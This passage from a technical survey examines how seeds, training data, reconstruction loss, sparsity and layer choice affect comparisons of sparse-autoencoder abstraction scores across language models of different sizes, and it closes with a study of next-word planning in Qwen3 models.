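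*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* fixed the dictionary size instead and found the opposite order. It calls a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs. With dictionaries of 16,384 features, 56% to 68% of features were stable in Gemma 2 2B, depending on the layer, compared with 34% to 51% in the much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The two studies also used different activations and matching rules, so dictionary size may not fully explain the reversal. Still, whether larger models seem to have more reproducible features than smaller ones may depend on whether researchers match expansion factor or dictionary size.

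The study's main experiment used 96 random seeds on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, fired less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%) and contributed much less to reconstruction. As a group, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of the model's activations in every run, which suggests that the SAEs often found the same structure but divided it up differently.

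Unstable features are also less abstract. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions and 11.3% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. A dictionary with more unstable features will therefore make the model's features look more related to spelling. The effect on an average is probably modest. If the unstable share rose from 8% to 20% and all the other features resembled the stable ones, "substring" would appear in about 17% of descriptions instead of 14%.

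As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%. The type of SAE makes a larger difference. With about the same L0, a standard ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty had 0.3% unstable features, compared with 9.8% for a TopK SAE. However, the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%. If a study used one type for the small model and the other for the large model, this difference would be mixed with any effect of model size.

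### Diminishing returns from more data

The amount of training a dictionary needs depends on what researchers want from it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3 8B. They used 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million. They counted shared features by the same rule as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK, in the table, is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features across a batch of tokens.

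| Features shared with the 500-million-token dictionary | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |

Reconstruction converged much sooner. It was measured by how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, compared with a baseline that replaces them with zeros. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens scored less than one percentage point higher on average than those trained on 5 million.

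However, a dictionary can score high on this measure even when its copied activations make the model much worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues report that their GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, even though GPT-4 with the copied activations predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Still, a similar reconstruction score doesn't mean that two dictionaries have the same features.

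Cutting the training data from 25 million to 5 million tokens reduced the shared features from 17% to 2% for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. In the earlier example, training with equal compute would require the same fivefold cut for the wider model. The effect would probably be much smaller at the billions of tokens used for Gemma Scope, because additional tokens bring diminishing returns.

In the ReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, absorption was about 10 percentage points higher on average after training on 500 million tokens than after 5 million. A dictionary trained on more data could therefore have general features that fail to activate in more of the cases they should cover, which would make the model look less abstract. In two of the 16,384-feature configurations, L0 also fell by about 8%, so greater sparsity may account for some of the increase in absorption.

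Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the seed. Two of the three example pairs they print have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Dictionaries with different seeds would probably share even fewer features. Without a second 500-million-token run, it is also unclear how close these percentages are to the highest agreement one could expect. The paper describes using each activation once and keeping the number of training steps fixed. These are hard to reconcile at a constant batch size, so the runs on less data may differ in more than the variety of their data.

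### How large a gap between models has to be

A difference between two models means little unless it exceeds the variation between seeds on one model. In an invented example, a researcher trains three SAEs with different seeds on each model and computes an abstraction score for each SAE. The small model's SAEs score 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, and the large model's score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.47. The averages are 0.41 and 0.44, but the standard error of this 0.03 gap is about 0.027, nearly as large as the gap. With only one SAE per model, the researcher might have reported a gap of 0.09 in favor of the large model or 0.04 in favor of the small one.

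Abstraction scores may vary less between seeds than individual features do, because an average over thousands of features can stay the same while the features change. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training runs robust to a change of seed at three layers and several sparsity levels. Neither Paulo and Belrose nor *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports how much an abstraction score varies between seeds. A twofold gap like the one Anthropic describes seems unlikely to come from seeds alone, but a gap of a few percentage points could.

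Public dictionaries may not allow this check. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so researchers have to train more SAEs themselves to estimate the variation. They could also build a dictionary from features that recur across several runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* did this and kept nearly the same explained variance after brief further training. Since stable features tend to be more abstract, researchers comparing two models would have to do this for both or for neither.

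Retraining with new seeds reveals only random variation. If every SAE for the larger model trains on a fifth as many tokens as those for the smaller model, they will all tend to miss the same rare concepts, and their scores may be similar but biased in the same direction.

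## Reconstruction loss and sparsity

Even fully trained dictionaries of the same size can explain different shares of the variance in their models' activations, for example 70% for a small model and only 55% for a large one. In that case, an abstraction score would cover a larger share of what the small model represents.

The usual measure of this gap is the fraction of variance unexplained, which *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines as

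$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x})}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an autoencoder that always returns the average activation scores 1. Gao and colleagues also use the average activation as the baseline for their normalized loss.

### A law for dictionary size and sparsity

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 until the loss stopped improving, and then fitted a formula to the results. If *n* is the dictionary size (*F* in earlier formulas) and *k* is the number of active features on each token, the loss is

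$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. *A*(*k*) sets its overall level, and the exponent α(*k*) sets how fast it falls. Doubling the dictionary cuts the reducible loss by about 12% when α(*k*) is 0.18 and by about 7% when it is 0.10. The second term, *B*(*k*), is the floor, the loss that remains however many features the dictionary has.

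All three quantities depend on sparsity. With rounded constants, the fit for GPT-4 is

$$A(k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The values below follow from these formulas.

| | *k* = 32 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Floor *B* | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Loss with 16,384 features | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Loss with 131,072 features | 0.42 | 0.34 |

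Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowers the smaller dictionary's loss about as much as making the dictionary eight times as large. The exponent also rises with *k*, so extra features help more when more of them can be active. The law holds only while *k* is small compared with the activation dimension, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches that dimension.

The floor is the least certain part of the formula because it is an extrapolation. When Gao and colleagues fitted loss against training compute instead, the curve leveled off at 0.09, which the formula above can't reach at any realistic *k*. They also point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could copy every activation perfectly by having a feature for every possible direction. Researchers would learn nothing about the model from such a dictionary. *B* therefore describes the dictionaries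 that training finds at practical sizes.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the language model, using a series with GPT-4's architecture and training setup that ranged from about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to GPT-4 itself. They kept *k* at 32 and took activations five-sixths of the way through each model. Larger models needed more features to reach the same loss. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so each increase in dictionary size reduced the loss by less. They plot these results as curves and don't give fitted constants for each model.

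An illustrative case shows how quickly the required dictionary can grow. Suppose α is 0.1 for both models and the larger model's *A* is 1.2 times as large. For the two reducible losses to be equal, the dictionary sizes must satisfy

$$1.2\,A\,n_{\text{large}}^{-0.1} = A\,n_{\text{small}}^{-0.1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{n_{\text{large}}}{n_{\text{small}}} = 1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

A 20% difference in *A* becomes a sixfold difference in dictionary size. This factor depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.18, the value for GPT-4 with *k* = 50, the factor would be about 2.7.

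A difference in exponents has a similar effect, which grows with dictionary size. If *A* is equal but α is 0.11 for the small model and 0.10 for the large one, the large model needs 2.6 times as many features to match a 16,384-feature dictionary on the small model, and four times as many to match one with a million features.

The number of features a large model needs to match a small model's loss also depends on their floors. Suppose the small model has *A* = 1, α = 0.1 and a floor of *B* = 0.10, so that 16,384 features give a total loss of 0.48. If the large model has the same α and floor but an *A* of 1.2, it needs about 101,000 features to reach 0.48. With a floor of 0.15, it needs about 418,000. With a floor of 0.50, no dictionary can reach 0.48 without more active features, so researchers must either allow more or accept a worse fit.

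The GPT-4 result is consistent with larger models representing more concepts, but it could also arise because larger models usually have wider activations, and 32 active directions cover a smaller share of a wider space. The result is good evidence that dictionaries of the same size don't fit all models equally well, but it doesn't show how many more concepts the larger models have.

The main later evidence is *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), which fitted the law to 844 public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It fitted each layer separately because the law's constants differ by layer. At *k* = 50, it related each layer's exponent to the geometry of the layer's activations, including how strongly they curve away from a flat surface. Layers from both models followed a common trend. With a simpler estimate of the exponent, based on two dictionary sizes,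 a regression fitted to either model explained more than 92% of the variance in the other's exponents.

So the shape of a layer's activations may predict the exponent better than the model's size does. But the two Gemma models differ only about fourfold in parameters, while compute in the GPT-4 series varies a millionfold. The dictionary sizes common to all layers range from 16,000 to 65,000 features for the 2B model and from 16,000 to 128,000 for the 9B. Training length also varied with dictionary size, so Zaher and colleagues say their results apply to these SAEs and not to fully trained ones in general.

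With a floor included in the fit, the exponents at three layers of Gemma 2 2B were 0.38 to 0.40, about twice the GPT-4 value at the same *k*. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger models have worse exponents, but the support is weak because the two studies used different types of SAE, training schedules and layers.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

Part of the unexplained variance comes from concepts too rare to have a feature at the current dictionary size. Another part may come from structure that a sum of a few fixed directions can't approximate well at any practical dictionary size.

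Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split SAE error into two parts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Linear error is the part that a linear function of the activation can predict, and nonlinear error is the rest. The best linear function for each SAE explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in its error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. They infer that the features a larger dictionary would add are mostly in the linear part.

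They then trained new SAEs on each kind of error from a 16,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. The differences are small, so the split probably doesn't cleanly separate missing features from everything else. Both kinds of error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise with no effect on the model.

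Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of existing features. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise. Zaher and colleagues recount that Gao's team trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional vectors and found a scaling exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real GPT-2 activations of the same width. Reconstruction of such noise would improve so slowly with dictionary size that the remaining loss would look like a floor.

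Curvature offers a second explanation. A combination of a few directions is flat, so it can only approximate a curved surface. Zaher and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 features on 150 artificial surfaces, varying curvature and number of dimensions independently. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature explained more of the variance in the error left by the largest dictionary (51%, compared with 23% for dimension). Dimension explained far more of the variance in how fast the loss fell (82%, compared with 9% for curvature). It is not known whether this error would persist in real models with unlimited dictionaries.

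A poorer fit can bias an abstraction score in either direction. Suppose a complete description of a paragraph and its translation would have 30 shared features and 15 more for each language, for an overlap of 30/60, or 0.50. If the SAE misses ten language-specific features on each side, the overlap rises to 30/40, or 0.75. If it misses 15 of the shared features instead, the overlap falls to 15/45, or 0.33. The first error seems more likely when the SAE misses rare details. The second could happen if the model represents some abstract ideas as dense or curved patterns.

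Reconstruction error also varies across text. Engels and colleagues found that tokens a small dictionary reconstructs poorly tend to be reconstructed poorly by larger dictionaries too. If such tokens are more common in one language, features missing from the dictionary could lower the measured overlap between languages even when the model's representations are shared. The average loss over all text would not reveal this effect.

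### When extra features divide up one concept

Adding features lowers the loss, but the new features need not represent new concepts. A single concept can take up several dimensions. For example, a model might place the days of the week around a circle, so one direction can't represent all of them. Researchers call a multi-dimensional feature like this a feature manifold.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, the SAE divided the circle into arcs, and each feature fired only on its own arc, which they call "tiling". Adding features shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, which kept falling until the circle had dozens of features.

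To see what tiling would do in a large dictionary, they treated training as a problem of sharing out *N* features among concepts. If concept *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ, and giving it *n*ᵢ features leaves a loss of *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), the best division minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

A concept that is simply present or absent needs only one feature, and a second doesn't help. If all concepts are like this, a dictionary of *N* features will represent the *N* most common ones. But additional features for a manifold can keep reducing the loss. Suppose a manifold is present on 10% of tokens, and one more feature would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. Averaged over all tokens, the loss would fall by 0.0001. The first feature for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens might reduce the loss on that token by 1, but the average would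 fall by only 0.000001. The hundredth or thousandth feature for a common manifold can therefore reduce the average loss more than the first feature for a rare concept.

The outcome depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept be proportional to *i*^−(1+*s*), and let the loss on each manifold fall in proportion to *n*^−β. If β is greater than *s*, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

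$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+s)}$$

With *s* = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times as large would find only about 25 times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were simple. With a small enough β, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

In this case, enlarging a dictionary to match another model's loss would mostly add features that divide common concepts more finely. The average feature would become narrower, and counting features would greatly overestimate the number of concepts.

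Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime, because they don't know how common real concepts are or what shape real manifolds have. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of only about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 features. But when the strength of the feature also varied, which they think is more realistic, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension. They consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in practice.

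Their estimate of *s* is harder to use. When they ranked the features of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, frequency scaled as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They take this to suggest an *s* of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a power of −(1+*s*), which would make *s* negative and favor the harmless regime. Firing rates could also be misleading if the SAEs have already split or absorbed some concepts.

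They also looked for signs of tiling at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tiling should make many features on one manifold point in nearly the same direction, but few features did. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, though in the one dictionary they checked closely, the neighbors were all dead. This is some evidence against large-scale tiling, at least at that layer.

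### What to hold equal

Researchers comparing two models can match their SAEs on L0, on variance explained, or on how well each model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. SAEs matched on one of these measures can still differ in other ways.

| Held equal | Still free to differ |
|---|---|
| L0 | Variance explained, effect on predictions, dictionary size |
| Variance explained | L0, dictionary size, effect on predictions |
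| Loss with the reconstruction in the model | L0, dictionary size, which features the SAE learns |

Matching L0 is the easiest rule to apply because *k* sets it directly in a TopK SAE, but SAEs with equal L0 can differ in reconstruction quality, even on the same model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained for a specific domain with Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The domain-specific SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance at every L0. Some results can hold despite such differences. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* found the same qualitative pattern when it repeated its Gemma 3 analysis on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs of a different size and training method. This gives some confidence in the order of its test conditions, but doesn't show that the size of overlap scores can be compared between models.

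Two dictionaries can explain about the same share of variance but differ greatly in how often their features fire. The GPT-4 formula gives a loss of 0.43 for a dictionary of 16,384 features with *k* = 128, and 0.42 for one of 131,072 features with *k* = 32. The average feature fires on 0.78% of tokens in the first dictionary and 0.024% in the second. If features fired independently and equally often, the sets of features active in two unrelated 100-token texts would have an overlap of about 0.37 with the first dictionary and 0.01 with the second.

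Changing *k* also changes the features. For GPT-2, Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single feature performed on each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. Performance first improved as *k* rose, then got worse. Features were harder to explain by simple token patterns at higher *k*. A researcher who raises *k* for the larger model to reconstruct both models' activations equally well could therefore make the larger model's features look less tied to particular words.

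Retraining an SAE for every *k* takes a lot of compute, and an ordinary TopK SAE reconstructs activations poorly if researchers raise *k* well above its training value. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* describes a single 65,536-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B to work at any *k* up to 128. It matched or outperformed SAEs trained separately for each sparsity level. With SAEs like this for both models, researchers could adjust *k* until the two SAEs reconstructed activations equally well, without changing either dictionary.

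The third rule comes closest to measuring the effect on the model's predictions, which some reconstruction errors harm more than others. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between reconstruction loss and harm to predictions when the model, L0 and type of SAE were fixed. The relationship differed between types of SAE, with TopK doing less harm at the same reconstruction loss. The direction of an error may also matter. Engels and colleagues recount that SAE errors at first seemed to harm predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later tests found no such difference when the random change was in the direction of the difference between two real activations.

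It is also unclear what "equal" should mean for two models. The share of performance recovered depends on how badly each model performs when its activations are set to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer to use the training compute of a model that predicts equally well. This measure is easier to compare across sizes, but it requires a series of trained models as a reference.

Two SAEs can match on two of these measures and still have very different features. Ghosh and colleagues list two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that both recovered 99.5% of the model's performance, with L0s of 1,700 and 1,678. The researchers trained them on different amounts of data, selected in different ways. Absorption was about 10% in the first and 27% in the second. Both SAEs are unusually dense, with an L0 not far below the activation dimension of 2,304, and the difference in absorption could be smaller at ordinary sparsity.

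## Which layer is compared

Autoencoders trained on different layers of the same model can learn quite different features, even with the same dictionary size, L0 and training procedure. A comparison between models therefore depends on which layer researchers choose in each, and most layers of a 42-layer model have no obvious counterpart in a 26-layer model.

### Why the middle layers differ from the ends

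A language model's activations at the input contain little more than token embeddings, so an SAE trained there can find few features other than tokens and groups of similar tokens. Attention adds information from the rest of the text, so later layers can represent phrases, topics and ideas. The last activations have to produce a score for every possible next token, so their features tend to track particular output tokens. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* describes a gradual shift in GPT-2 from representations that resemble the input to ones that resemble the prediction. The middle layers have more room to represent general concepts.

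*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) measured this change in a model of patient records, where the tokens stand for entries such as lab results and diagnoses. At the input, 45.7% of features fired on only one type of token. By layer 6, the average feature fired on about 30 types. This result may not hold for text, but *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports something similar in language models. Features for single tokens are most common in early layers and features for pairs of tokens in later ones, so a feature from a later layer can still be tied to a short string.

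*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the same sentences, without using a dictionary. At the first layer, sentences with scrambled words aligned almost as well as intact ones. With depth, scrambled sentences aligned less well, while paraphrases moved closer to the originals.

A feature that matches no particular token isn't necessarily abstract. Liu and Deng point out that such a feature can have a precise role in directing attention, by changing which tokens a given token attends to or how strongly later tokens attend to it.

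Templeton and colleagues had a good reason to search the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, since they expected to find abstract features there. But comparing two models at their midpoints also assumes that both have reached the same stage of processing. This assumption may be especially risky at the midpoint. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a sharp change around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on predictions for later tokens but still affected the current prediction. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token probabilities.

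### Same index or same relative depth

The simplest rule is to compare layers with the same number. Layer 13 is halfway through Gemma 2 2B but only 31% of the way through the 9B model, so this rule makes sense only if both models do about the same amount of processing per layer. The rule can fail even when the models have the same number of layers. *Lngram* (2026) added a lookup memory to a language model and found that several middle layers of the modified model most resembled layers two or three positions deeper in the original.

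Relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total, has better support. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations. Layers at the same relative depth generally matched best. The researchers infer that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) reports a similar pattern between Llama 2 chat models of different sizes run on programming problems.

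So layers have approximate counterparts, at least within a family, but a given property can still peak at different relative depths in different models. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity from ten epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast, and tested how well each layer's activations predicted it. In four GPT-Neo models trained on the same text, the best layer moved toward the input as the models grew. In the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, the best layer was about three-quarters of the way through. In the largest, with 20 billion, the best layer for most recording sites was in the first quarter. Predicting brain activity doesn't test abstraction, but an abstraction score could shift in the same way.

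In an invented example, two models both reach a highest abstraction score of 0.60. The smaller model has 26 layers and peaks at 65% of its depth, while the larger has 42 layers and peaks at 50%. In both, the score falls by 0.08 for every 10 percentage points of depth away from the peak.

| Where the researchers compare | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 of each | 0.48 | 0.45 |
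| 50% of depth | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 57.5% of depth | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 65% of depth | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Each model's peak | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average over all depths | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparing the models only at their midpoints would make the larger one look more abstract by 0.12, while comparing them at 65% of depth would make the smaller one look more abstract by the same amount. Their most general features are equally general but occur at different depths. Scoring every layer, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would show this shift.

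### The layer with the highest score

Comparing each model's best layer gives the right answer in this example because the scores contain no error. Real scores contain error, so picking the highest one favors the model with more layers. Suppose the true score is 0.50 at every layer of both the 6-layer and the 32-layer Pythia model, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the highest of the 6 scores will be about 0.54 and the highest of the 32 about 0.56, even though the models are equally abstract.

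Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyze this effect for studies that search all pairs of layers in two models and report the most similar pair. If the models are unrelated, the expected maximum satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}] \le \mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread, *C* is a constant and *M* is the number of layer pairs. For a score computed separately at each layer of one model, *M* would be the number of layers. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, and neighboring layers tend to have similar errors, so the advantage is usually smaller than independent errors would suggest. It matters most when one model is very shallow or the real difference is only a few hundredths.

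A shallow model can also lack a layer near the depth where the score would be highest. With 6 layers, adjacent layers are about 17 percentage points of depth apart, so the nearest one may be 8 points from that depth. In the example above, that would lower the score by nearly 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues correct for the search across layers by shuffling which inputs correspond, repeating the search each time, and checking whether the real maximum exceeds the shuffled ones. For translation overlap, researchers could pair paragraphs with the wrong translations and take the best layer in each shuffle. This accounts for chance similarity, but not for errors in scores that are well above chance. To correct for those errors, they could choose the best layer on one set of texts and report its score on another. If the errors come from the SAE's random seed, new texts won't help, because the same dictionary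 produces both scores. The researchers would have to choose the layer with one SAE and score it with another trained from a different seed.

### Matching layers by similarity

Researchers can also let the activations determine which layers correspond. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar to one another. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) uses it to match each layer *j* of one model to a position in another. It takes the five most similar layers and averages their positions, weighted by similarity:

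$$a_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top 5}} S_{ij}\, i}{\sum_{i \in \text{top 5}} S_{ij}}$$

where *S*ᵢⱼ is the CKA between layer *i* and layer *j*. Averaging over five layers means that one noisy value can't determine the match.

CKA also depends on the activation dimension, *d*. Gröger and colleagues show that its chance level grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. A measure based on shared nearest neighbors avoids most of this problem. With 10 neighbors and 1,001 inputs, unrelated layers share about 1% of their neighbors, whatever their width. Earlier work had found that vision and language models become more alike with scale. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for width and depth, this finding largely disappeared for CKA-type measures, but agreement about nearest neighbors remained. The effect of width is probably less serious when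 finding a layer's counterpart, because all the candidate layers in a given model have the same width.

Matches may also be less reliable in early layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used bias-corrected CKA to compare 23 language models in a representation called J-space. Similarity between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 at 60% to 87% of depth.

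More seriously, similarity matching can hide the effect under study. If a large model represents text more abstractly than a small one at every relative depth, the best match for a small model's layer may be an earlier layer of the large model that is equally abstract. The study would then find no difference in abstractness between the matched layers. Similarity matching is therefore a poor test of whether one model has more abstract features than another, though it is useful for finding where two models do the same processing.

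### The same dictionary fits some layers better than others

Even correctly matched layers may not be equally easy to reconstruct. The best evidence comes from the layer-by-layer fits in *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher et al.), which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B, using only residual-stream SAEs.

In both models, reconstruction error rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle, dipped and then jumped in the last few layers. A higher L0 reduced the error at every layer but didn't change this pattern. The benefit of a larger dictionary also varied by layer. At an L0 of 50, the exponent for dictionary size was high near the input, fell to a low point in the middle and peaked about five-sixths of the way through. That peak was within about 0.03 of the exponent Gao and colleagues had measured for GPT-4 at the same relative depth. Their GPT-4 scaling law may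 therefore overestimate how much extra features reduce error in middle layers.

Zaher and colleagues had enough dictionary sizes at three layers of Gemma 2 2B to estimate a loss floor. When they left the floor out of the formula, the exponent fell from 0.23 at the least curved layer to 0.12 at the most curved, which means a dictionary four times as large cuts the loss by 27% at the least curved layer and 15% at the most curved. When they included a floor, the three exponents were almost the same, so most of the difference between layers came from the floor. At all six layers where they could estimate a floor, three in each model, it was higher where the activations were more curved and varied in more directions locally.

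Manifold structure, the shape that the activations form, predicted the exponents well. Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B. A flexible curve based only on relative depth fitted slightly better, but this is weak evidence because neighboring layers are so similar. A harder test was to predict the exponents for a block of layers after fitting without that block or the layers next to it. Curvature and local dimension together explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B, while the best depth-only formula explained only 18% in the 9B and did worse than guessing the average in the 2B. Relative depth is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a given dictionary will fit, although the evidence comes from only two models in one family.

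The choice of layer affects abstraction scores because the middle layers, where researchers expect the most general features, are among the hardest to reconstruct. In the model of patient records, the SAEs explained the least variance at layer 6, where features covered about 30 token types on average. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) found that activations in four small BERT models were sparsest at the embedding layer, became less sparse with depth and then grew sparser again near the end. A fixed L0 may therefore allow too few active features in the middle layers. If a study compares the hardest layer to reconstruct in one model with an easier layer in another, the SAEs will leave different amounts of variance unexplained, even with identical settings.

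Researchers can choose a different dictionary size for each layer, but this makes features harder to compare across layers. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) used 2,688 features for the first two layers of an eight-layer model and 4,480 for the last three, on the reasoning that deeper layers encode more entangled meanings. Any difference between the early and late features could partly come from the 67% increase in dictionary size.

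### Residual stream, MLP output or transcoder

Researchers also choose where within a layer to take activations. Because the residual stream accumulates the output of every earlier block, an SAE trained on it can find features computed much earlier. It will also tend to find features for the current token at any depth. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that residual activations stayed very similar to those produced by single-token inputs across all the models and layers it tested.

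Templeton and colleagues had two other reasons for using the residual stream. It has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden layer, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. Using it should also reduce what they call cross-layer superposition, where a model spreads one feature over several layers. An SAE on a single MLP block would capture only part of such a feature, while the residual stream contains the sum of the parts written up to that layer.

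An SAE trained on an MLP block's output reconstructs only what that block adds to the residual stream. Suppose a model detects sarcasm in a text at layer 10, and this information stays in the residual stream until layer 20. Residual-stream SAEs could have a sarcasm feature at all of these layers, but MLP-output SAEs would have one only where a block writes that information. Abstract features would therefore appear across more layers with residual-stream SAEs than with MLP-output SAEs, even in the same model.

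Transcoders combine the two views because they take the MLP's input and predict its output. A concept that attention brings in from another token gets a feature only if it helps predict that output. If ten consecutive blocks strengthen the same concept, separate transcoders for each block may have ten features for it. A cross-layer transcoder could instead have one feature, at the first of those layers, that also contributes to the other nine. Its layer profile therefore shows where features first become useful rather than everywhere the concept is present.

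The choice between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can bias a comparison of model sizes even if researchers use the same site in both models. If deeper models spread the same computation over more layers, as Csordás and colleagues suggest, per-layer transcoders could find more copies of each abstract feature in the deeper model. The count of abstract features would then rise with the number of layers even if the number of abstract concepts stayed the same. Cross-layer transcoders should reduce this duplication, but only to the extent that training merges the copies.

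## Comparisons across sizes within one model family

Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, most of their design and a similar approach to training. Comparing a small one with a large one therefore avoids many of the differences that complicate comparing Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. Researchers studying Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have also used dictionaries of the same size for every model, which makes their studies the closest so far to a controlled test. The expansion factor, the number of layers and parts of the training still vary between models.

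### Planning a word ahead in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen studied whether larger Qwen3 models are more likely to plan what they will write. They define planning as having an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a suitable lead-in to it (backward planning).

To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant", so a model that reliably chooses "an" has probably already selected the noun. One test of this used 458 descriptions of professions and other nouns, 105 of which call for "an". All five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, chose correctly in more than 80% of the "a" cases. In the "an" cases, the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time.

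A second task involved arithmetic. "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because one dog remains. In singular cases like this, the two smallest models failed, the 4B model scored slightly below chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right. The small models can do the subtraction, since they write phrases such as "there are 1 dog", but they fail to match the verb to a number they haven't written yet.

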